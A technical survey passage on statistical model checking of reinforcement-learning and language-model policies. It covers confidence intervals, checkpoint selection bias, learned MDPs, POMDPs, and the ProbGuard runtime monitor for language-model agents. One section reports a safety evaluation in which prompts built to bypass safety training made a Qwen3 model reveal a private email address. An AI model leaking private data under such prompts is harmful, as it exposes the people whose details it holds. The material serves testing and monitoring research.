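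No mixture of the two speeds is this dangerous, because driving at normal speed all the time gives only 0.10. The interval MDP produces a valid but loose upper limit because it no longer records which probabilities belong to the same action. An ordinary MDP that keeps the two actions separate would give the correct range of 0.01 to 0.10.

Smaller regions give tighter limits, but each added variable multiplies the number of regions, so state-space explosion occurs again. The engineer also needs the network's weights, because querying the network at a few points does not show what it does elsewhere in a region. However, the result has no sampling error and holds for every state in the region, though it still depends on the model of the environment.

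### Black-box environments and misleading training curves

Most environments for training neural policies are ordinary programs without a formal model. Many use the Gymnasium interface, which requires only a function that starts a new run and a function that carries out an action and returns the new observation and reward. *PyDSMC* (Gros, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Python tool that performs SMC through these two functions. The user writes the property as a short function that scores a finished run. The guarantee holds only for the simulator program and the way it draws its starting conditions.

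PyDSMC supports sound interval methods but uses the textbook ones by default. In one of the eight benchmarks, an agent must cross a grid with moving obstacles. After 1,000 runs, the tool reported a collision probability of 0.0 with an interval from 0.0 to 0.0. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data extends to 0.0037.

Sound methods can also fail if the user enters a wrong limit on the reward. For a driving benchmark, Gros and colleagues give 150 as the highest possible total reward, but the individual rewards they list add up to 250, and the measured mean was 209. No method for bounded rewards can keep its guarantee if the true mean is above the limit.

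Checking properties separately can explain a poor average reward. The agent on the grid reached the goal in 49% of runs and had no collisions, but its runs averaged 112 steps out of a possible 144. Gros and colleagues concluded that it often stood still until time ran out.

They also examined the common practice in reinforcement learning of judging a network by its training curve, which shows the average reward of recent training runs. In two tasks, including Racetrack, they did extra runs after every training step only to evaluate the current network. The training curve was mostly outside the 95% interval from these evaluation runs. One reason is that a network in training tries random actions to learn. Each point on the curve also averages a limited number of runs, and the network changes during those runs, so the curve doesn't measure the performance of any single policy.

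Researchers usually keep the checkpoint, a saved copy of the network, from the point where the training curve is highest. In both tasks, performance in the evaluation runs peaked at a different time, and the checkpoint chosen from the training curve performed substantially worse than the best one. Gros and colleagues looked for exceptions and found a few tasks in which the curve was accurate enough, but researchers can't identify these tasks without evaluation runs.

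### Choosing the best of many policies

Evaluating every checkpoint and keeping the best is a good way to find a policy, but using the same runs as evidence of that policy's quality introduces a new error.

Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints, each with a true crash probability of 0.10 on ice. An engineer tests each one in 1,000 runs and keeps the one with the fewest crashes. A typical checkpoint crashes about 100 times, but the lowest count among the 20 is about 82 on average. The engineer would report a crash probability of about 0.082, although the true probability is 0.10 for every checkpoint.

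The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval does not correct this. It lies entirely below 0.10 if a checkpoint has 81 or fewer crashes, which has a probability of about 2.3% for one checkpoint chosen in advance. The probability that at least one of 20 checkpoints has so few crashes is more than a third, and the engineer then picks such a checkpoint. Running each checkpoint 100,000 times would narrow the intervals, but the selected checkpoint's interval would still miss the true value about as often.

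There are two standard corrections:

- *Fresh runs.* The engineer uses the first 20,000 runs only to choose a checkpoint, and then tests that checkpoint in 1,000 new runs. The choice cannot have been influenced by luck in the new runs, so the ordinary 95% interval is valid.
- *A divided error budget.* The engineer calculates each of the 20 intervals at 99.75% confidence instead of 95%. The probability that any of them misses its true value is then at most 20 × 0.25% = 5%, so the selected interval is valid as well. This holds even if all checkpoints face the same random conditions, because adding up the error probabilities does not require independence.

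For intervals as narrow as before, the divided budget needs about 2.4 times as many runs per checkpoint, or 48,000 in total, compared with 21,000 for the first method. The extra runs are worthwhile if the engineer wants to make claims about all 20 checkpoints. If only the winner matters, testing it with fresh runs takes fewer runs overall.

In a heat map with 300 cells and a separate 95% interval for each, as many as 15 intervals can miss the true crash probability on average. The cell with the highest estimate probably ranks highest partly by chance, so an engineer should test it again before quoting a number for it.

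Fresh runs only work if the engineer accepts the result. An engineer who rejects a bad result and tests another checkpoint is now selecting among the fresh results.

### Searching and verifying in turns

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026) automates this kind of repeated testing. The program searches for network weights that work well on a stored set of scenarios, each consisting of an initial state and a sequence of disturbances. It then draws new scenarios and checks whether the policy stays safe and earns a minimum reward. It adds any scenarios with violations to the stored set and resumes the search. Once a check finds no violations, the program returns the policy with a PAC guarantee that, with confidence at least 1 − δ, the probability of a violation in a new scenario is at most ε. In the experiments, both ε and δ were 1%.

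For one fixed policy, 459 scenarios without a violation are enough for this guarantee. A policy that violates the requirements with probability above 0.01 would pass all of them with probability below 0.99⁴⁵⁹, which is just under 1%.

Drawing new scenarios in each round avoids testing a policy on scenarios that the search has adapted it to. But the program stops at its first success, and the published algorithm uses the same δ in every round, so the chance of wrongly accepting a policy grows with the number of rounds. Suppose the search produces 20 policies in a row with violation probabilities just above 1%. If each round used 459 scenarios, each policy would have about a 1% chance of passing, and the program would have about an 18% chance of accepting one of them.

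Dividing δ among the rounds would fix this. Round i could receive δ/(i(i + 1)), for example, since these shares never add up to more than δ. The tenth round would then require 926 scenarios without a violation instead of 459, a modest increase.

The published certificates may well be valid without this correction. Curcio and colleagues report that each required well over 1,000 consecutive scenarios without a violation. A policy with a violation probability above 1% has less than a 0.005% chance of passing 1,000 scenarios, so the total error probability would stay below 1% for about 230 rounds. In their proof, however, they apply the guarantee for a single test to the final policy and do not mention the number of rounds.

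Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 publicly available policies for simulated walking robots on safety alone, and only 6 passed. Their own policy for the humanoid robot received a certificate for a total reward of at least 12,240. The best average they cite for a conventional method is 11,888. Their search took an estimated 10,911 hours of computation on a single processor core, whereas conventional methods took between 5 and 20 hours on one graphics card. They write that their humanoid never falls, whatever its initial state, but the certificate is weaker, since it allows violations in up to 1% of simulated scenarios.

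### Language models inside a simulation

A language model can replace the network in the simulation loop, but each decision takes much longer. Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues tested a small language model in *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (2026). They used the Schelling model, a simulation of segregation in which agents on a grid move if too few of their neighbors are similar to them, and one agent used the language model to classify its neighbors. Twenty simulations took 8,917 seconds, compared with about 2 seconds without the language model. At this speed, 9,701 runs would take about 50 days.

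Twenty runs were enough for Blando and colleagues because they accepted an interval 0.1 wide and the results varied little. They found no significant difference in the share of satisfied agents. This is weak evidence that the language model makes good decisions, because the grid had about 320 agents, so a mistake about one agent's satisfaction directly changes the share by only about 0.003.

In preliminary tests, the two smallest language models sometimes got stuck and never completed an answer. A tester has to decide in advance how to score such runs. Leaving them out would produce an estimate that covers only the runs in which the model completed an answer.

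### Text generation as a Markov chain

Language models can also be checked without sampling. Each time a model extends a text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Spieker and colleagues build a Markov chain in which each transition adds a token and each state is the text so far, rather than a position in a game as in the earlier Frozen Lake experiments. Because each transition lengthens the text, the chain has no loops, and PRISM can calculate the probability of a property in one pass from the finished texts back to the prompt.

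The full chain is far too large, since even a vocabulary of 53 tokens gives 53²⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens. The program therefore drops tokens with a probability below 0.5% and texts with a total probability below 0.0001, and it stops after 20 tokens. It records how much probability it has dropped, which gives a guaranteed interval for the probability of each outcome. For example, if the remaining correct texts have a total probability of 0.90 and the remaining incorrect texts 0.04, the program has dropped 0.06. The true probability of a correct text is then between 0.90 and 0.96, and that of an incorrect text is between 0.04 and 0.10.

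The first test used a small model that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. After training on 15% of the data, the model gave the right answer for every part in the test set when it always chose the most likely token. But an average of 9.3% of its probability lay on texts that the program had dropped, so if the deployed model samples tokens according to their probabilities, it will sometimes produce one of these texts.

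Spieker and colleagues also checked whether the steps were in the right order. For a model trained on 10% of the data, none of the remaining texts had steps out of order. But the program had dropped 15.5% of the probability on average, so this result does not rule out violations. For a model trained on half of the data, the probability of a correctly ordered plan was at least 0.90 for every part in the test set.

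In the second, harder test, the model generated chemical formulas with a vocabulary of about 2,700 tokens, and building the chain took an average of eight minutes per prompt. For 110 of 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. For the other 90, valid molecules had an average probability of 0.084, and completed formulas of any kind had 0.248. The remaining 0.752 belonged to texts the program had dropped, cut off or rejected as malformed. Based on these figures alone, the average probability of a valid molecule could be anywhere between 0.084 and 0.836, so they don't show that the model usually produces invalid ones.

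Longer texts make the interval even less informative. If two tokens are equally likely at every position, each text of 14 tokens has a probability of about 0.00006, so the program drops all of them and the interval runs from 0 to 1. The method also requires the model's token probabilities. Its result holds only for the prompts tested and for one setting of the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses tokens. For planning models trained on 30% and 70% of the data, at least 97% of parts met the 0.90 threshold at the normal temperature of 1.0, but this share fell sharply at 1.3.

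### Sampling from a programmed distribution of prompts

Sampling remains possible for long answers and for models whose token probabilities are unavailable. The tester must precisely define the prompts to sample from. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language for writing such definitions. A Lumos program selects random elements from a graph of concepts, combines them into a prompt, sends it to the model and passes the answer to a judge, which may be a text comparison or another language model. Lumos then calculates a Clopper-Pearson interval from the judge's verdicts.

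In one experiment, a driving simulator produced images of roads in clear weather and heavy rain, with and without obstacles. Two small open models from 2023 and 2024 answered questions about the images. The table gives the 95% intervals for the probability of a correct answer.

| Question | Model | Clear weather | Heavy rain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a right turn possible? | LLaVA | 0.89–0.96 | 0.50–0.62 |
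| | Qwen2-VL | 0.78–0.88 | 0.03–0.10 |
| Is it necessary to stop? | LLaVA | 0.19–0.30 | 0.58–0.71 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.49–0.61 | 0.79–0.90 |
| Does a building block the route? | LLaVA | 0.58–0.73 | 0.48–0.63 |
| | Qwen2-VL | 0.76–0.88 | 0.81–0.91 |

Chaudhary and colleagues emphasize Qwen2-VL's result for right turns in heavy rain, which is the worst of 12 and so needs the same correction as the best of 20 checkpoints. Dividing the error budget by 12, with the reported 200 images per experiment, raises the upper end of the interval only from 0.10 to about 0.12, so the failure is real. The correct answer was always "yes", so the model's mistake was to advise against a turn that was possible, although they describe the failure as unsafe. LLaVA's poor results on stopping in clear weather are more worrying, because in at least one case it missed a barrier directly ahead.

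The interval is valid only if the runs are independent and the judge stays the same. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require that external tools keep no memory between runs and do not change during the experiment. A provider that updates the judge model halfway through would violate the second requirement.

The result also measures how often the judge flags answers rather than how often the model gives harmful ones. Suppose a model gives harmful answers with probability 0.001, and the judge detects all of them but also flags 1% of harmless answers. The estimate will approach about 0.011, which is 11 times the true probability, and more samples will not correct this error.

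Another experiment measured how often models reveal a private email address when the prompt includes instructions designed to bypass their safety training. For each of 50 prompts, a separate program calculated lower and upper limits on the probability, over all possible answers, that the model would keep the address private. Lumos then estimated the average of each limit over the whole distribution of prompts. Either estimate could be wrong, so Lumos divided the error budget, allotting δ/2 to each.

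For a version of Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, the resulting interval for the probability of keeping the address private was 0.52 to 0.76, averaged over ten such experiments. The model therefore reveals the address with a probability of at least 0.24. When Chaudhary and colleagues instead sampled one answer per prompt with the model's default token-sampling settings, the interval was 0.94 to 0.99. The default settings make many of the harmful answers less likely, but the second interval does not apply if a user changes those settings.

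## Learning transition probabilities and handling open choices

An estimate from sampled runs applies only to the policy used in those runs. If the delivery company changes the policy, it has to sample again, and if it wants to find the best policy, there may be too many to compare this way. With two speeds to choose from in each of 20 states, there are 2²⁰ policies, or about a million, but only 40 combinations of state and action. Estimating the transition probabilities for these 40 combinations, then using them to calculate how policies perform, can therefore take less work.

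### From samples to an interval MDP

Kueffner and colleagues describe the usual procedure as a loop. The program samples transitions, infers an interval for each probability, and solves the resulting interval MDP for its worst and best cases. If the answer is too imprecise, the program repeats the loop with more samples.

Take the vehicle on ice, and suppose that an engineer knows its three states but none of the probabilities. The engineer simulates 10,000 steps at each speed and, to keep the example simple, gets exactly the expected counts:

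| Speed | Keeps driving | Arrives | Crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9,000 | 900 | 100 |
| Slow | 9,500 | 495 | 5 |

Six probabilities have to be inferred. For all six intervals to be correct with 95% confidence, each is allowed a sixth of the 5% error probability. At normal speed, this gives a Clopper-Pearson interval of 0.0076 to 0.0129 for the probability of a crash and 0.0827 to 0.0979 for that of an arrival.

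The worst case combines the highest crash probability with the lowest arrival probability:

0.0129 / (0.0129 + 0.0827) = 0.135.

The remaining probability, 0.904, goes to "keeps driving", whose interval includes this value. The best case is 0.0076 / (0.0076 + 0.0979) = 0.072. For slow driving, the same calculation gives a range of 0.002 to 0.032. The two ranges do not overlap, so the engineer can conclude that the best policy is always to drive slowly and that its crash probability is at most 0.032 (the true value is 0.01).

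In a larger model, value iteration does the same for each state. In each iteration, it picks an action and the most or least favorable probabilities within the intervals.

For a single policy, learning a model first wastes data. The 10,000 steps at normal speed amount to about 1,000 complete runs with 100 crashes. A direct estimate from these runs, using half of the error budget, gives an interval of 0.080 to 0.124, which is narrower than the learned model's 0.072 to 0.135. The learned model's interval is wider because it has to account for several probabilities being wrong in the harmful direction at once.

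Meggendorfer and colleagues recover part of this loss. Their program ignores probabilities that cannot affect the property, and it can replace a group of states with a single large step from entry to exit, which leaves fewer probabilities to estimate. They combined this with better intervals and, on nine models, matched the precision of the earlier method with between 2 and 134 times fewer samples. The largest reduction, from 61,140 samples to 455, was on a model of a network protocol with a deadline.

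### Known and unknown successors

Researchers distinguish three levels of prior knowledge. In a white-box model, the engineer knows all the probabilities and doesn't need to sample. In a grey-box model, the engineer knows which states can follow each action but not how likely they are, as in the example above. In a black-box model, the engineer doesn't know even the possible successors.

Black-box models raise a problem that more data cannot solve. Suppose a parked vehicle stays still in all of 10,000 observed steps. The probability that it eventually rolls away is 0 if its brake never slips, but 1 if the brake slips with a probability of one in a million per step. Even in the second case, there is a 99% chance of seeing no slip in 10,000 steps, so the observations barely help to distinguish the two cases.

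The usual remedy is to assume a number p_min such that every transition is either impossible or has a probability of at least p_min. If a set of states had an exit that the engineer overlooked, n samples of the action concerned would all miss it with probability at most (1 − p_min)ⁿ. Setting this to at most δ gives

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min).

For δ = 0.05, this requires 299 samples if p_min is 0.01, but about three million if p_min is one in a million. The engineer also has to divide δ among all the actions that might contain an exit.

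A step bound removes the need for this assumption, because a sufficiently rare unknown transition has little effect over a bounded number of steps, even though it can determine long-run behavior. After 10,000 steps without a slip, the upper end of the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval is 0.00037 per step, so the vehicle rolls away within 200 steps with probability at most 0.071.

How realistic it is to assume a known p_min depends on the system. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019), in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games*, consider it a light assumption, because an engineer can read such a bound from a model in PRISM's language without building its states. With a black-box simulator or a real road, the engineer has no such model to read and must assume how rare the rarest possible event is, which is often what they want to find out.

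Ashok and colleagues also measured how much knowing the successors helps in practice. They ran their algorithm for up to 30 minutes on 16 combinations of model and property. With known successors, the final interval was less than 0.1 wide in all 16. With unknown successors and only p_min, it was that narrow in 6, and in 5 others it still ran from 0 to 1. These results were still a large improvement on an earlier method, which they calculated would have needed about 10³³⁸ steps on one 272-state model before it could update any estimate.

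### Repeating the loop without losing the guarantee

Each pass through the loop produces new intervals, and the program stops when the result looks precise enough, so the optional stopping problem arises again. According to Kueffner and colleagues, most earlier methods for learned MDPs used the whole error budget δ in every pass, which invalidates those methods' proofs. The practical effect may be small, because most of these programs use the very cautious Okamoto bound. Kueffner and colleagues looked for an implementation with this bound that reliably fails and found none.

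Ashok and colleagues did divide the budget, giving δ/2 to the first pass, δ/4 to the second and so on. (Their published program contained a bug and did not divide it properly.) This is sound, but the shares shrink so fast that they can cancel the benefit of new data. Suppose that a program makes a pass after every 100 samples of an action. By pass i it has 100i samples, and the Okamoto error is

√((ln(2/δ) + i·ln 2) / (200i)).

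As i grows, this approaches √(ln 2 / 200) = 0.059 and never falls below it. A simple fix is to double the number of samples between passes, or to use shares proportional to 1/i², which shrink more slowly.

Confidence sequences avoid dividing the budget over time. A 95% confidence sequence gives an interval for each number of samples, and with probability at least 0.95, all of these intervals contain the true value. The program can therefore check the result at any time.

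One way to build such a sequence is to test every candidate value q for the unknown probability. Before each step, the program uses the earlier steps to assign a probability to each possible outcome. After the step, it divides the probability it assigned to the actual outcome by that outcome's probability under q, and it multiplies these ratios over all steps. If q is the true value, the mean of this product is always 1, and the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The sequential probability ratio test uses the same reasoning. The program rejects each q whose product reaches 20, and the remaining values form the 95% interval.

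For example, suppose no crash occurs in 1,000 steps. A simple rule assigns "no crash" a probability of 1/2 at first, then 2/3, then 3/4 and so on. The product of these probabilities is 1/1,001, so the ratio for q is 1 / (1,001 × (1 − q)¹⁰⁰⁰). It exceeds 20 for every q above 0.0099, so the interval ends there. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which requires the number of steps to be fixed at 1,000 in advance, ends at 0.0037. The first interval is wider because it remains valid whenever sampling stops.

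Kueffner and colleagues compared 20 methods on 16 models by counting the samples each needed to reach a given precision. For each model, they divided a method's count by that of the best method, then took the geometric mean of these ratios as the method's score. The 2019 method, which they had reimplemented and improved, scored 50, and their best confidence sequence scored 1.3. They describe this as a 50-fold saving on average, but the ratio of the two scores is closer to 38.

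Only part of the saving comes from confidence sequences in the narrow sense. The old three-step loop with Clopper-Pearson intervals and 1/i² shares already scored 5.9. Kueffner and colleagues' new program scored 1.6 with Clopper-Pearson intervals, a divided budget and growing gaps. That program updates its estimates after every step and uses them to decide which actions to sample next, which seems to matter about as much as the choice of interval.

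### Choices that no probability governs

A learned interval MDP gives bounds for both the best and the worst policy, but the program has to store every transition it has seen, which brings back state-space explosion for very large models. Ordinary SMC needs little memory, but it needs a rule for making the open choices, such as those of other drivers. If these drivers choose at random, the simulations do not show how likely a crash is under their worst possible behavior.

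Lightweight strategy sampling tests many strategies, or policies, each of which is a fixed way of making these choices. *Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) represents each strategy by a 32-bit number. When a run reaches a state with k available actions, the simulator combines this number with a description of the state and applies a hash function to get a seemingly random number. The remainder when the hashed number is divided by k determines the action. The same strategy therefore makes the same choice whenever it returns to a state, without the program storing a table of choices.

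The input to the hash function determines what information a strategy can use. If the input contains only an observation, the strategy cannot depend on the hidden state. Including the earlier steps of the run lets the strategy depend on history.

The program estimates the crash probability under each sampled strategy and keeps the highest. As with the best of many checkpoints, it has to divide the error budget among all the strategies it tests. If the interval for one strategy starts at 0.25, the maximum crash probability over all strategies is at least 0.25. The samples don't give an upper bound on this maximum, since an unsampled strategy might be worse.

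Suppose another driver can yield or go at each of ten moments, which gives 1,024 strategies. One of them leads to a crash with probability 0.3, and each of the others with probability 0.01. A sample of 100 strategies misses the dangerous one with probability 0.91, and the highest estimated crash probability is then close to 0.01. Running each sampled strategy a million times would not correct this, because the dangerous strategy would still be missing from the sample. With 40 such moments there are about a trillion strategies, more than the 4.3 billion values that 32-bit numbers can represent.

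The engineer could set an upper limit if they knew how likely a random strategy is to be optimal, but D'Argenio and colleagues note that finding this probability essentially means solving the original problem. Strategy sampling is therefore more useful to a designer, who can use a good strategy even if a better one exists, than to a safety inspector, who cannot rule out dangerous behavior among the other drivers just because sampling found none.

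### ProbGuard

In the learned models discussed so far, the engineer knew the states in advance. The states of a language-model agent can't be listed this way, because each includes the whole text of the agent's earlier steps. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) replaces this state with a handful of yes-or-no statements and learns a Markov chain over them. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying and enforcing the safety of such agents, and *ProbGuard* is the only one based on a probabilistic model.

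One of their examples is a household agent that must not leave the kitchen for too long while the stove is on. ProbGuard builds the chain as follows:

1. An expert chooses the statements: the stove is on, the agent is in the kitchen, the agent has been away longer than the limit. Each possible combination of answers is a state.
2. The program runs the agent, translates each run into a sequence of these states, and counts the transitions. With the stove off and the agent in the kitchen, the next state had the stove on in 31 of 184 cases, or 16.8%.
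3. The program adds one imaginary observation to each transition that the expert considers possible. If a state has four possible successors and 184 recorded visits, a successor that never occurred gets probability 1/188 instead of 0.
4. PRISM calculates, for each state, the probability that the agent never reaches an unsafe state.

While the agent works, a monitor looks up the probability for the agent's current state. If that probability is below a threshold θ, the monitor either halts the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

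The algorithm of Wang and colleagues collects runs until a formula indicates that the calculated probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. The formula includes a factor for how strongly small errors in the transition probabilities affect the result. This factor was between 1 and 481 in the household tasks, but between 10⁷ and 10⁸ in a second application, to self-driving cars. The car stays in the same abstract state for thousands of steps, so a tiny error in the probability of leaving that state changes the long-run result considerably. For ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the household chains would need between 530 and 100,000 runs. For the cars, Wang and colleagues switched to a weaker guarantee that covers only the property being checked and needs 185 to 1,016 runs.

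Wang and colleagues used 30 runs per chain in their experiments, and they acknowledge that none of the tested models therefore has the PAC guarantee. The formula, which comes from a 2020 paper by Bazille and others, is also in doubt. Meggendorfer and colleagues could not derive that paper's sample bound from the work it cites, whose analysis does not cover probabilities near 1/2.

The monitor's measured effect does not depend on this guarantee. The household agent used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024. The table shows how many of the agent's tasks ended unsafely and how many it completed.

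| Intervention | θ | Unsafe | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Halt | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Halt | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Halt | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Halt | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warning in the prompt | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Per 100 tasks, halting at the strictest threshold prevented 38 unsafe outcomes but reduced completed tasks by 49. The warning prevented about 27 unsafe outcomes and reduced completed tasks by about 12, which is a much better trade-off if the remaining 14 unsafe outcomes are tolerable. Wang and colleagues learned a separate chain for each task from runs of that task, so these figures do not show how well the monitor would work on a new task.

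The self-driving tests used Apollo, a driving system without a language model, in seven scenarios that ended in a collision or a traffic violation. The monitor gave a warning before every violation. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on separate safe drives and gave warnings 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead. Three of the seven warnings came less than a second ahead, and the shortest was useless because the monitor takes about 0.1 seconds to do its calculation. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning time rose to 38.66 seconds, but the false alarm rate was 100%, so the earlier warning is not evidence of better prediction.

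### When the abstract state omits something important

A Markov chain assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to the future. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few yes-or-no statements may leave out part of the history, and that their PAC guarantee does not cover this error. For instance, an agent that misread its instructions early on may act on the mistake for the rest of the task, even though it appears in none of the statements.

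The error can be large. Suppose 10% of runs have a hidden fault that lasts the whole run and causes a crash with probability 0.2 per step, while the other 90% never crash. An engineer unaware of the fault records many ten-step runs and fits a chain with a single driving state.

A faulty run crashes within ten steps with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 0.893, so the average run has 0.0893 crashes. It lasts 10 steps without the fault and 4.46 on average with it, which makes 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 4.46 = 9.45 steps overall. The fitted crash probability is 0.0893 / 9.45 = 0.00945 per step. The chain then gives these predictions:

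| Steps | Learned chain | Truth |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 − 0.99055¹⁰ = 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 1 − 0.99055¹⁰⁰ = 0.61 | 0.10 |

The chain's prediction is right for ten steps, so a check against the original data would not reveal a problem. For 100 steps, the prediction is six times too high. In the chain, every surviving vehicle faces the same risk at each step, but in reality nearly all faulty vehicles have crashed by step 100 and the rest are safe. Fitting the chain to runs of 100 steps would give a crash probability of about 0.0011 per step. This is nearly right for 100 steps but gives 0.011 for ten steps, an eighth of the true value.

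More runs narrow the interval around 0.00945 and the range of the interval MDP, but both describe an average over two kinds of vehicle, so the engineer becomes more confident in the wrong number. Confidence sequences don't help either, because they assume that each visit to a state draws from the same distribution. Kueffner and colleagues state that their method, like the others they discuss, requires exact knowledge of the current state.

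The chain can also make danger look too small. Suppose that the fault causes near misses instead of crashes, again with probability 0.2 per step, and that three near misses in a row are enough to destroy the cargo. For any three consecutive steps, the true probability is

0.1 × 0.2³ = 0.0008.

Averaged over all runs, a near miss has probability 0.02 per step. A memoryless chain therefore gives three near misses in three steps a probability of 0.02³ = 0.000008, a hundred times too low. Near misses cluster because they happen to the same few vehicles, but the chain gives every vehicle the same probability of a near miss.

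A better choice of states can fix some of these errors. If the state records whether the last step was a near miss, the estimated probability that another follows is 0.2, and the chain gives the correct probability for three in a row. But after one quiet step, the state no longer shows that the vehicle is faulty. The chain therefore gives the sequence near miss, quiet step, near miss a probability of about 0.00026, when the true value is 0.0032. Recording whether any near miss has occurred so far would fix this too, because a single near miss proves that the vehicle is faulty.

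The engineer can look for such errors by checking whether the estimated probabilities depend on how long a run has lasted. In 10,000 runs of the crash example, about 200 vehicles (2%) crash in the first step, but only about 27 of the 9,134 still driving (0.3%) crash in the tenth. In a true one-state chain, the two rates would be the same. This test does not detect every hidden variable, and it requires enough runs to estimate the rates separately. Thirty runs are rarely enough.

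If the question concerns 100 steps and the simulator can run that long, the safest method is to simulate runs of 100 steps and count the crashes. Each run then either has the fault or doesn't, and the estimate approaches 0.10 even if no one has thought of the fault.

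## Policies that act on observations

In the last example, a hidden fault misled an engineer who fitted a chain to recorded runs. A policy may lack the same kind of information and then has to choose its actions from sensor readings. The standard model of this situation, the POMDP, extends an MDP with a set Z of observations and a function O that assigns an observation to each state. States with the same observation look identical to the policy. During a run, the policy collects a history z₀, a₀, z₁, a₁, … of observations and its own actions. A policy is observation-based if it makes the same choice whenever the history is the same, whatever the true states were.

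Suppose the delivery vehicle cannot see ice but can feel its wheels slip. In each step that leaves it still driving, its wheels slip with probability 0.3 on ice and 0.01 on a dry road. The state now consists of the road condition, the latest slip reading, and whether the vehicle is driving, has arrived or has crashed. The observation contains everything except the road condition.

### What memory adds

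A memoryless policy bases each action only on the latest observation. For example, the vehicle could drive slowly for one step after each slip and at normal speed otherwise. With one bit of memory, it could drive slowly for the rest of the trip after the first slip.

Let x be the crash probability of this second policy on ice, before any slip. In the next step, the vehicle crashes with probability 0.01 and keeps driving with probability 0.90. If it keeps driving, there is a probability of 0.3 that it slips and drives slowly from then on, which leaves a crash probability of 0.01:

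x = 0.01 + 0.90 × (0.7x + 0.3 × 0.01), so 0.37x = 0.0127 and x = 0.034.

The table compares four policies. For the last column, we assume that 2% of trips are icy and that speed does not affect safety on a dry road.

| Policy | Crash on ice | Crash over all trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always normal speed | 0.100 | 0.0025 |
| Slow for one step after each slip | 0.086 | 0.0022 |
| Slow for the rest of the trip after the first slip | 0.034 | 0.0012 |
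| Always slow | 0.010 | 0.0007 |

Driving slowly all the time is the safest option, but it doubles the average trip from 10 steps to 20. The policy with one bit of memory removes most of the danger on ice and slows down unnecessarily on only about 8% of dry trips.

Memory can fully make up for a missing sensor. Volk and colleagues modified their orchard game so that players cannot see how much fruit is left on each tree. The best chance of winning stays at 0.631 because players can count what they have picked. If the game starts with random fruit removed, counting is no longer enough, and the best chance is 0.660, compared with 0.666 for players with a full view.

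The loss can be much larger. *Verification of indefinite-horizon POMDPs* (Bork, Junges and colleagues, 2020) gives a nine-state example in which a policy that acts on the state reaches its target with probability 1. The best memoryless policy that acts only on observations reaches it with probability 0.58. A policy that uses memory only to distinguish the first step from later ones achieves 0.64, and no observation-based policy achieves 0.70.

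A policy with limited memory is a finite-state controller. It has a finite set of memory nodes and two tables. For each node n and observation z, one table gives the action γ(n, z) and the other gives the next node δ(n, z). The policy that remembers whether a slip has occurred needs two nodes.

### Testing one fixed policy

As noted earlier, a fixed policy that sees only part of the state still produces an ordinary Markov chain. If the policy has a memory, each state of this chain consists of an environment state s and a memory node n. As Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies*, define it, the chain moves from the pair (s, n) to the pair (s′, n′) with probability

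P(s, γ(n, O(s)), s′) if n′ = δ(n, O(s)), and 0 otherwise.

If the policy remembers its whole history, the memory node becomes that history and the chain has infinitely many states. The chain is then usually impossible to solve, but a simulator can still sample it because each run visits only finitely many states.

Because the simulator keeps the full state, SMC works as before and needs no extra runs, however little the policy sees.

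This depends on two conditions that are easy to violate in practice. The first is that the policy's memory starts each run as it would in actual use. If a tester sends the vehicle with one bit of memory on 10,000 icy trips without resetting the bit, the wheels slip within the first few trips and the vehicle drives slowly on all the others. The estimated crash probability then approaches 0.01, although a vehicle that starts each trip with a cleared memory crashes with probability 0.034. If the deployed system carries its memory from one trip to the next, as a language-model agent with saved notes might, resetting it is a mistake, and a run should cover the whole series of trips or start with memory contents typical of actual use.

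The other condition is that the checker evaluates the property on the true state. Suppose the vehicle detects collisions with a bumper sensor that misses one in five, and the test program counts crashes by reading this sensor. For a vehicle that always drives at normal speed, the estimate then approaches 0.0020 instead of 0.0025, and more runs do not correct the error. In a simulator, the program can read the true state. On a real road, it needs a better source of information than the policy's own sensors.

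### Asking about every policy

Testing a fixed policy does not tell us whether a better one exists. A designer might want to know whether any policy could meet a requirement with the available sensors. A security analyst might want to know how likely the cleverest possible intruder is to reach a protected room. Bork and colleagues point out that treating the building as an ordinary MDP often makes the computed worst case too pessimistic, because the intruder in that model knows the full state, including any secret code.

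Madani, Hanks and Condon proved in 2003 that no algorithm can compute, for every POMDP without a step limit, the highest probability with which a policy reaches a set of target states. Approximating this probability is also impossible in general. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* (Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), no algorithm can reliably distinguish POMDPs in which it is above 2/3 from those in which it is below 1/3. In a fully observable MDP, the same probability takes polynomial time to compute. Bork and colleagues explain the difference intuitively by noting that the best policy in a POMDP may need its entire history.

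This result does not rule out solving a particular POMDP, and several related questions are easier:

- With a limit of 200 steps, the number of possible histories is finite, so the problem is solvable in principle. Even with only two possible observations per step, however, there are 2²⁰⁰ observation sequences, or about 10⁶⁰.
- If later events count for less, an algorithm can approximate the result, because everything after some point hardly matters. Bork and colleagues consider such discounting inadequate for some safety analyses, since it makes a late accident look less likely than it is.
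- Fijalkow and colleagues note that the highest probability of staying safe forever can be approximated in every POMDP. The designer who wants to avoid bad states is therefore in a better position than the analyst who has to bound an intruder's chance of reaching them.

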